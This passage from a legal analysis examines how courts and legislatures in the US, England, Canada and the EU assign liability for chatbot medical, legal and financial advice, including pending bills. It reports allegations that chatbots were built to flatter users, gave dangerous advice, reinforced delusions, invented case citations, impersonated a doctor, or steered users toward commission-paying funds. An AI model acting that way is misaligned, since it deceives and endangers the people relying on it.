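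This distinction leaves *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, largely intact, so someone who sues over bad medical advice will have to present it as a design fault. A complaint that a chatbot recommended the wrong painkiller sounds like an objection to an idea, while a complaint that it ignores allergies in the user's stored profile sounds like one about a defect. Another possible defect is failing to ask about symptoms. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, users left out symptoms, and the models often never received that information.

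Even if other judges widely follow *Garcia*, product liability also helps people less when they lose only money. Most states don't allow product claims for purely financial losses, which they leave to contract law. Malpractice law has no such limit, and clients routinely sue lawyers over money alone. So if a user lost a valid legal claim because of a chatbot's advice, her lawyer would have a strong reason to argue that the company acted as a professional and not just as a manufacturer.

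A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI, filed in California state court, comes closer to an ordinary malpractice case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegations that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lungs). Because he received the advice himself, his case could require a court to decide what OpenAI owes its users. He would also need to prove that he would have sought care sooner without ChatGPT and that earlier treatment would have prevented some of the harm.

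### The states' consumer protection suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and misled consumers about its safety. They also allege that ChatGPT can give dangerous medical advice, reinforce delusions and encourage users to harm themselves or others. Florida filed a similar suit in June.

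The states want civil penalties, damages and orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. These measures do little to address the allegation about medical advice to adults. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, so the potential cost to OpenAI is large.

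Consumer protection law lets the states avoid several obstacles that a user would face. They can argue that OpenAI misrepresented its product without proving that ChatGPT acted as a doctor or that a particular answer fell below a doctor's standard of care. OpenAI's arbitration clause doesn't bind them either, because they never agreed to it.

But a deception claim depends on a difference between what a company says and what its product does. OpenAI might answer such a claim by describing the risks more frankly, much as Schwab could have kept its cash allocations if it had explained them. Many states also prohibit unfair practices, which can include conduct a company has disclosed. A court that found it unfair to train a medical adviser to flatter its users would be imposing something close to a duty of loyalty. The suits are less than two months old, so it is too early to tell whether any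 court will rule that way.

### How an English court might decide

English law has a more orderly way of working through these questions. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), accountants had wrongly told a mortgage lender that it could use a favorable accounting method for certain financial contracts. The lender lost millions when it discovered the error and had to end the contracts early. The UK Supreme Court set out six questions for negligence claims. Suppose that a user in England describes a swollen calf and shortness of breath, a chatbot tells him to rest, and he has a pulmonary embolism two days later. The court would ask:

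1. *Does negligence law cover this kind of harm?* It covers physical injury. For a purely financial loss, the user would normally have to show that the company had assumed responsibility for the advice.
2. *Which risks did the company have a duty to guard against?* The answer depends on the purpose of the advice. If the company offers its chatbot for checking symptoms, the obvious risk is that someone with an emergency stays at home.
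3. *Did the company breach its duty?* The court would need a standard of care, and English law has not settled on one for chatbots.
4. *Did the breach cause the loss?* The user would have to show that he would otherwise have gone to the hospital in time.
5. *Is the loss closely enough connected to the risk in question 2?* In *Meadows v Khan* (2021), a doctor wrongly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for hemophilia. The woman had a son with both hemophilia and autism, and would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the gene. The doctor had to pay the extra costs of the hemophilia but not those of the autism, because the consultation was only about hemophilia.
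6. *Is there another reason to refuse compensation?* The harm might be too remote, for example, or the user might have unreasonably failed to limit it after his symptoms got worse.

A court can also reduce damages if the claimant was partly to blame. In *Grant Thornton* it halved them.

The second question would probably be the most disputed. In *Darnley v Croydon* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give patients misleading information, even through staff with no medical training. A hospital that replaced its receptionist with a chatbot could hardly claim a weaker duty. But a company with no other connection to the user could argue that *Darnley* depended on the relationship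 between hospital and patient.

Disclaimers would protect the company less than in the United States. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, and requires their other terms to be fair. A $100 cap like OpenAI's would therefore fail in the embolism case. If the user had lost money instead, the company could still argue that its warnings showed it had never taken responsibility for the advice. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a disclaimer protected a bank that had given a careless credit reference.

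A Canadian tribunal has already applied similar law to a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages. The case was easier than most disputes over professional advice because the airline was describing its own fares and the correct answer was elsewhere on its website. But it shows that a cheap, informal tribunal can handle losses too small for a malpractice lawyer to take on.

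### Professionals who relied on AI

When a lawyer files something that an AI system made up, courts hold the lawyer responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended them after the court asked for copies. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. Anyone who signs a federal court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Asking a chatbot whether its own citations are real doesn't meet that requirement, as Nippon's experience with *Carr v. Gateway* shows.

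Penalties have become more severe since then. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers, so she publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to disciplinary authorities. England's High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who cite invented cases risk prosecution for contempt of court. In a case it decided at the same time, 18 of 45 citations were to decisions that didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

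People without lawyers have the same responsibility. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man representing himself to pay $10,000 toward his opponent's costs after finding that only two of his 24 case citations were genuine. He said he had hired an online consultant and had not known the consultant would use AI. Dela Torre likewise signed her own filings, so Nippon's ordinary remedy would have been to seek sanctions against her.

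This rule works reasonably well for lawyers, who can check a citation in minutes and risk losing their licenses, but less well for people without legal training. Either way, whoever signed the document bears the cost, and the company whose system generated the fake case usually pays nothing.

### Whether chats are privileged

Clients can speak openly to their lawyers partly because attorney-client privilege normally prevents an opponent from forcing either of them to reveal what they said. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that the privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. The defendant had used Claude on his own initiative to write reports about his possible defense, and later sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy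 allowed the company to collect users' conversations and disclose them to others. He also refused to treat the reports as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation, because the lawyers had not asked for them.

In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He refused to make the plaintiff, who was representing herself, hand over records of her work with ChatGPT. He treated the chats as protected work product. A litigant generally loses that protection only by sharing the material with an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. He considered ChatGPT a tool, not a person to whom she had disclosed her thinking.

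The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, since they concerned different protections and one of the litigants had lawyers. Under *Warner*, Dela Torre could probably have protected her drafting sessions. But she may have given up the privilege covering her lawyer's message by uploading it. Neither ruling binds other courts.

A fiduciary duty could stop a company from selling a user's legal questions to advertisers, but the company would still have to obey a valid court order to produce them. Accountants and many financial advisers also owe their clients confidentiality but have little or no privilege in court. If lawmakers want people to be able to discuss a legal problem as freely with an AI adviser as with a lawyer, they will have to create a privilege for those conversations.

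### Which theories have survived, and what the cases leave out

Product liability claims have made the most progress. Garcia's survived a motion to dismiss, as did her claims of negligence and deceptive practices. This progress is modest, because a judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's facts are true, and Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports a purely procedural victory in April 2026, when a California judge let the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself continue its federal suit against OpenAI alongside a related state case. The judge decided only that the suit didn't have to wait for the state case, and didn't address whether OpenAI had a duty to the man.

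The unlicensed-practice claim in *Nippon* has not yet passed this test. Neither Nippon nor Garcia nor Pennsylvania accused a company of breaching a fiduciary duty, and courts have not yet considered that theory for AI advice.

Settlements partly explain why there are so few rulings. Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, and Moen reports that dismissals followed in October. A company has most reason to settle the claims it expects to lose, because a defeat would help later plaintiffs. The cases that reach a judgment may therefore be weaker than average. A settlement is also poor evidence of fault, since it may have cost the company less than a trial.

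The cases are an even worse guide to how often AI advice does harm. Suppose that bad advice seriously injures 1,000 people, of whom 20 sue, and costs another million people $300 each, of whom one sues. The courts would see 20 serious injuries and one small loss, although the small losses were 1,000 times as common and totaled $300 million. Most of the prominent cases involve deaths or mental health crises, and few involve a missed deadline or a bad investment fund. Disputes over such losses may also go to arbitration, where the public never hears of them.

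People whom AI advice helped also don't appear in lawsuits, so the number of cases can't show whether chatbots are safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. People harmed because a chatbot refused to answer are missing too, since a company ordinarily has no duty to advise them.

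## Bills and proposals that put professional obligations on deployers

Judges have had to apply laws written mostly for people and physical goods to AI advice, but state legislatures are now considering bills specifically about chatbots. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the contents of these bills into six groups, one of which covers professional licensing. Some bills would bar a chatbot from giving advice that normally requires a license, while others would bar it only from claiming to hold one. Still others would let it answer but make the company liable if the advice harmed someone.

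| Measure | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Is care a defense? | Does a disclaimer help? | Who can sue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S7263, original text | Deployers | Advice that a person would need a license to give | Probably not | Not a notice that the chatbot isn't human | Anyone with actual damages | Replaced in May 2026 |
| New York S7263-A | Deployers | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional | Only if the user evaded safeguards | Not a notice that the chatbot isn't human | Attorney general | Passed neither house |
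| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers | Wording that implies a licensed health professional is advising | No | Only if the wording no longer misleads | Licensing boards | In force |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Anyone offering therapy | AI therapy, or an AI treatment plan that no professional approved | No | No | State regulator | In force |
| New Jersey A5607 | Developers and deployers | Injury to a user | No | No explicit rule | Injured users, attorney general | In an Assembly committee |
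| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Injury from a defective product | Mostly not | Contracts can't exclude liability, but warnings may affect what counts as a defect | Injured people | Due in national law by December 9 |

### New York's S7263

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. The original text, reproduced in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025), barred deployers from letting their chatbots provide "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime, or the unlawful practice of law, if a person provided it. The bill covered law and 13 groups of licensed professions, including medicine, nursing, psychology and engineering. It left out accountants and investment advisers, so the budgeting app could have kept recommending funds.

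The bill did not define "substantive", but a court would mainly have had to decide whether a person needs a license to give the same answer. A chatbot could have explained at length how settlements work, because anyone may publish a guide to settlements. Telling Dela Torre that she could reopen hers would have been much closer to practicing law. The test was therefore about as uncertain as the boundary of unauthorized practice. An early Assembly version, *Assembly Bill A6545A* (New York State Senate, 2025), was clearer but harsher, and prohibited "any medical or psychological advice".

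Under S7263, a deployer could have broken the law by giving excellent advice. Only people with actual damages could sue, so good answers would rarely have led to a lawsuit. But if an answer caused harm, the deployer probably couldn't have defended itself by showing that it had been careful. Suppose a chatbot recognizes 999 of every 1,000 pulmonary embolisms and doctors recognize 950. The deployer could owe damages to the one patient whose embolism the chatbot missed, while a doctor who missed one of the 50 that doctors fail to recognize would owe nothing if the mistake was reasonable.

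The duty applied to a "proprietor", meaning anyone who "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot for users. Developers that only license their technology to a proprietor were exempt. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, objects in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that this would exempt frontier models such as ChatGPT. He is wrong about ChatGPT, because OpenAI operates it and would be its proprietor. But his objection applies to a hospital that runs a symptom checker on another company's model. The hospital would be liable for a fault in the model's training, while the developer, which could correct it, would be exempt.

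In its client note *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects the bill's effect to depend partly on who counts as a proprietor when several companies are involved. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, handles this better. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, it would extend liability to deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system, so a hospital that used the system as intended would face less risk of liability.

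S7263 would have let anyone with actual damages sue, including people who were not users, and would have made willful violators pay the claimant's legal fees as well. If Illinois had such a law, Nippon might have a stronger claim under it than under its current theories against OpenAI, because it would not have to prove that OpenAI intended to disrupt a settlement.

Deployers would have had to tell users that they were talking to an AI chatbot, in type at least as large as any other on the page. That notice alone would not have protected deployers from liability. But the proposal did not address clauses that cap damages, such as OpenAI's $100 limit, or that send disputes to arbitration. Federal law largely prevents states from banning arbitration clauses anyway.

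### What became of the bill

Senators rewrote S7263 on May 26, 2026. The new version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would bar an operator from knowingly permitting its chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. It drops the private right of action. The attorney general would enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator would not be liable if a user intentionally got around its safeguards, but a notice that the chatbot isn't human would still be no defense.

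The rewrite brought the bill closer to its sponsor's description. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, wrote in March that people could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional, but the text at the time had no such exception. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, quotes a much broader aim of ensuring that only human professionals give professional advice.

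The narrower bill would probably let a chatbot that openly calls itself AI do everything ChatGPT did for Dela Torre. Impersonation could also be hard to prove, because the text presumes operators know that a chatbot can't lawfully practice a profession but apparently doesn't presume they know what a particular chatbot is claiming. Character.AI could argue that it didn't know about Emilie until Pennsylvania's investigator found the character.

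The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, the day the legislature adjourned, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists no later action. The Assembly's version reached third reading on June 1 but got no further, although New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) lists 37 sponsors. According to NYSAFP's *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026), bills that did not pass both houses die because 2026 was the second year of a two-year cycle, and they need new numbers in the next session.

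On October 28, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law prohibiting a dozen kinds of "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The version that legislators passed in June covered unsupervised therapy, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). From January 1, the attorney general will be able to seek damages or the shutdown of a chatbot. The law does not protect adults who rely on AI for legal or medical advice.

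### Titles, therapy and professional review

California has a rule similar to New York's rewritten bill. AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids developers and deployers from using wording in an AI system or its advertising that implies a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The boards that license those professions enforce it. The rule would cover Emilie's claim to be a doctor, but not a chatbot that is identified as software and misreads a blood test. It doesn't cover legal or financial advice.

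Iowa Legislature's *H.F. 2715* would require a chatbot to tell users that it is not licensed as a medical, legal, financial or mental health professional, and to repeat this every three hours during continuous use. Someone who asks one question about chest pain would see only the first notice. That notice may not help much, since the warnings researchers have tested did little to change people's decisions.

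Bans on AI therapy regulate the service itself as well as the use of professional titles. Illinois's HB 1806, passed in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, bars companies from offering AI that they have programmed to provide mental health care. Dechert contrasts these laws and Tennessee's SB 1580 with S7263, which covers a wider range of professions.

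The bans are easiest to apply to products that companies sell as therapy. A general chatbot may fall outside them even if millions of people tell it about their depression, because its developer doesn't offer it as therapy. A ban could therefore remove specialized products, some of which clinicians helped design, and leave their users with a general chatbot that no clinician has checked.

California's SB 903, introduced in 2026, would instead permit the AI's work but require a professional to review it. Review gives the client a licensed professional to hold responsible, but it is expensive. If a lawyer who charges $240 an hour spends ten minutes on each answer, each review costs $40. Faster review would be cheaper but might catch few errors, and the experiments with mock jurors suggest that reviewers are legally safer if they agree with the AI. A legislature that requires review should also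 require companies to record how often reviewers disagree with the AI and what they change.

### Strict liability in New Jersey

New Jersey's A5607, introduced in October 2026, would make a chatbot's provider liable for injuries even if the provider had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It would not ban the advice or require a professional to be involved. An Assembly committee approved the bill 5–1 with one abstention on October 19, and in mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee. The first committee's chair, Joe Danielsen, described the bill as a matter of taking "all reasonable care" (Pizarro, 2026, *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*), but it is stricter than that.

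The bill follows a model that three advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote for states to copy. The model, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), compares chatbots to chargers that start fires and airbags that fail to open. It applies to anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, so both the hospital and the developer of its symptom checker would be liable. EPIC told the New Jersey committee that the bill has "a robust liability framework".

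In some respects, the model bill is stricter than ordinary product liability, which requires a defect. Its liability section requires only that the provider caused an injury through the use of its chatbot. Suppose a chatbot correctly recommends an ordinary painkiller and the user has an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Read literally, the section would make the provider liable, although a doctor who gave the same advice would not be. A court might still require a defect, because the section classes chatbots as products.

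The model legislation also leaves "injury" undefined, so it is unclear whether losing money counts. It defines "covered harm" as death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency, but uses that definition for risk assessments. If courts follow the usual product liability rules, someone who lost a valid legal claim would recover nothing. New York's S5668, which stayed in committee, would have been clearer. BillTrack50 summarizes it as making deployers liable for incorrect information that causes financial or bodily harm.

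The model's privacy rules contain something close to a duty of loyalty. A provider may not use a person's chats to decide which product to advertise to them, and any paid promotion of a product counts as an advertisement. If the budgeting app asked about a user's savings and then recommended Fund A because of its commission, it would arguably break this rule. The user could sue for the greater of $5,000 and her actual damages, so even a $300 loss might be worth pursuing.

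Another rule in the model forbids wording that implies a chatbot's output is "equivalent to" a licensed professional's. This could prevent a company from advertising that its system matched doctors at diagnosing patients in a fair trial, which people choosing between a chatbot and an expensive appointment would want to know.

New Jersey's version would generally require companies to delete chat logs after two years, compared with five in the model bill. Earlier deletion would protect privacy but could destroy the best evidence of bad advice. A patient who learns in the third year that a chatbot misjudged her symptoms would need to have downloaded the conversation to have a record of it, which the bill would let her do.

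The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) uses nearly the same liability wording. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objects that the same answer can help one user and harm another, that nobody can predict every failure, and that fraud and negligence law already cover real wrongdoing. The painkiller example supports the first two points, but they are weaker when a chatbot makes the same mistake for thousands of people, because the company could find the pattern in its logs. Negligence is a reasonable alternative to strict liability in principle, but no court has decided what standard of care applies to an AI adviser.

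Ross Barnes, an AI consultant, told Giella that if one state treats chatbots as products, companies will build to the strictest standard instead of running a different version in each state. That is plausible for safety features such as asking about allergies. But for risky kinds of advice, a company could more easily check the user's location and refuse to answer in New Jersey.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

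EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put into national law a revised Product Liability Directive that expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. People will be able to claim compensation for physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files without proving that anyone was careless. Unlike under the American model bill, they will have to show that the product was defective, though courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

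The directive may not cover harmful advice. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive's preamble also states that information is not a product.

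A company would compare its chatbot to the newspaper, and an injured user would answer that the software itself was defective. The user's argument is strongest when the software works out what that particular person should do, as when an app miscalculates an insulin dose, and weaker when a chatbot repeats a mistake from a textbook. National courts will probably have to ask the EU's highest court which kinds of wrong advice count as a defect.

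The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost a lawsuit or bought a bad fund after following AI advice could not recover those losses under it. For physical injuries, it mostly places liability on parties that S7263 did not, namely the manufacturer of the software and the developer of a defective model inside it. A hospital that only uses the product is normally not liable unless it sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it. Companies can't use their contract terms to exclude or cap this liability.

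### A question about a deposit

A New York tenant who moved out three weeks ago might ask a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her $1,800 deposit "for cleaning" without sending an itemized statement. State law normally gives a landlord 14 days to return the deposit or itemize the deductions, and a landlord who does neither loses the right to keep any of it. A good adviser would tell her this, draft a demand letter, and explain how to use small claims court.

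Under the original S7263, the deployer could safely have let the chatbot state the 14-day rule. Letting it apply the rule to the tenant's dates and draft the letter would have been riskier, because a person who did that for her might be practicing law. A cautious deployer would have had the chatbot state only the rule and tell her to consult a lawyer, whose fee could easily exceed $1,800. If the chatbot had wrongly told her that the landlord could keep the money, and she had given up, she could have sued the deployer for her loss.

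The rewritten S7263-A would hardly change the answer. The chatbot could apply the rule and draft the letter as long as it didn't claim to be a lawyer. The bill would give the tenant no claim if the chatbot got the law wrong.

If New York adopted the model bill and courts counted lost money as an injury, the chatbot could give the full answer, but the provider would pay for mistakes. If one answer in 100 is wrong and costs the tenant her $1,800 deposit, the expected loss is $18 per answer. A provider that had to cover the full loss would have a good reason to make the chatbot ask for her move-out date and check the current statute. If this cut errors to one in 1,000, the expected loss would fall to $1.80. But a provider that earns nothing from free users might still have the chatbot refuse to answer.

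### Loyalty, engineering standards, insurance and safe harbors

A statutory duty of loyalty would go beyond these bills by forbidding a deployer to design its adviser to favor sponsors over users. Lange, Marks, and Richards and Hartzog have argued for different forms of this duty. It would be easier to enforce than a duty of competence, since auditors can test for favoritism and courts can take away a disloyal company's profit. But the statute would have to forbid specific practices. If it only declared companies to be fiduciaries, it would deserve Khan and Pozen's criticism that the label breeds complacency.

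Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would make AI engineering a profession, with required training, licenses, a code of conduct and malpractice liability. A licensed engineer could refuse an order to tune an AI medical adviser for engagement, and point out that obeying could end her career. But hundreds of people may work on one model, and few of them decide how it answers a question about chest pain. Software engineers have also shown little interest in licenses. The organization that runs US engineering examinations dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because few people took it. It would be more practical to license a few senior people who approve each release and would answer for it, much as Garfield's solicitors answer for its letters.

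Compulsory insurance would cover claims that companies can't pay themselves. The company behind the budgeting app, with $2 million in assets, would have to buy coverage for the harm the app might do, and an insurer that expected large claims would charge more or demand changes. Most American lawyers don't have to carry malpractice insurance, though Oregon and Idaho require it. AI is harder to insure than lawyers because one error can harm many people at once. If a faulty update injures 1,000 people at $200,000 each, the insurer owes $200 million. Insurers have been cautious, and since January 2026 they have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A legislature might therefore have to start with modest minimums or provide public reinsurance.

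A safe harbor would protect a deployer from liability if it gave a prominent warning, whereas under S7263 a disclaimer would not. It would cost deployers little, be predictable, and keep free advice available. But warnings seem to change few decisions, so a deployer could gain full protection while doing very little to protect users.

A better safe harbor would depend on what the adviser does. For questions about deposits, for instance, a deployer could earn protection if its chatbot asked for the state and the move-out date, linked to the current statute, and mentioned any deadline. A regulator could test whether it did these things. But somebody would have to write such a list for every common problem and keep it up to date.

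### Access and the interests of professionals

Roberts argues that S7263 would have most hurt people representing themselves, because deployers would have disabled anything close to legal help. This is a strong objection, since most low-income Americans with serious civil legal problems already get too little help. The bill's original definition of a proprietor also included organizations and government entities, so a legal aid group or court that offered a chatbot would have had the same duty as OpenAI.

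Supporters can reply that people are no worse off without bad advice. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care. In 2024 journalists at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Landlords who believed it, and the applicants they turned away, would have been better off without the chatbot.

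But these examples are reasons to improve the advice, and the original S7263 would have discouraged good and bad answers alike. Liability for harm at least lets a company keep answering where its system is reliable. Legislators worried about access could also limit strict liability to companies above a certain size, or require proof of negligence when the service is free.

Roberts also calls the bill a potential windfall for lawyers, since it would suppress a cheaper competitor. The state bar's AI committee supported it in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (January 2026). A profession's support doesn't make a bill bad, and lawyers have seen many cases invented by AI. But the original S7263 would have applied even to an AI adviser that outperformed the professionals, as the therapy bans do, so both protect incumbents whatever their purpose. Strict liability and a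 duty of loyalty don't reserve any work for doctors or lawyers, although lawyers would earn fees from the lawsuits.

### Vagueness and free speech

Roberts points out that S7263's original text didn't explain what it means to "permit" an answer, so a deployer could not tell whether it would be liable for every output or only for those it knew about or had carelessly failed to prevent. He also calls it a legal fiction to ask whether an answer would be illegal if a person gave it. This second objection is less convincing, because courts routinely ask what a hypothetical reasonable person would have done.

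The definition of legal practice has long been unclear, but human advisers rarely give advice that comes close to its limits. A popular chatbot might give thousands of borderline answers a day, and its deployer can't consult a lawyer about each one. The model bill reduces this problem for some of its duties by letting the attorney general write detailed rules. A legislature could authorize similar rules for advice, with examples of allowed and prohibited answers.

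Whether these laws violate the First Amendment depends largely on what they prohibit, and courts disagree about laws that restrict advice. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Texas could not stop a veterinarian from advising pet owners remotely without examining their animals. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), a nonprofit that wanted to help people respond to debt collection lawsuits challenged New York's ban on legal advice by non-lawyers. Another appeals court held that the ban restricts speech but that the state could justify it under a less demanding test, and sent the case back to the lower court. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which applied strict free-speech rules to a ban on conversion talk therapy, makes it harder to argue that professional advice gets little protection.

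A company would also have to show that a chatbot's output is protected speech, a question Judge Conway declined to decide in *Garcia*. It could argue instead that its users have a right to receive the information. A ban on AI therapy doesn't favor one viewpoint over another, so it might survive more easily than the law in *Chiles*.

Rules against falsely claiming a license are the safest from constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and Roberts himself recommends a narrow law of that kind. Liability for careless personal advice is also fairly safe, since courts have long allowed malpractice suits over speech. The original S7263 was more vulnerable because it covered accurate advice from a chatbot clearly labeled as one. The model bill is intended to withstand constitutional challenges, but its ban on implying equivalence with professionals could fail when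 the claim is true.
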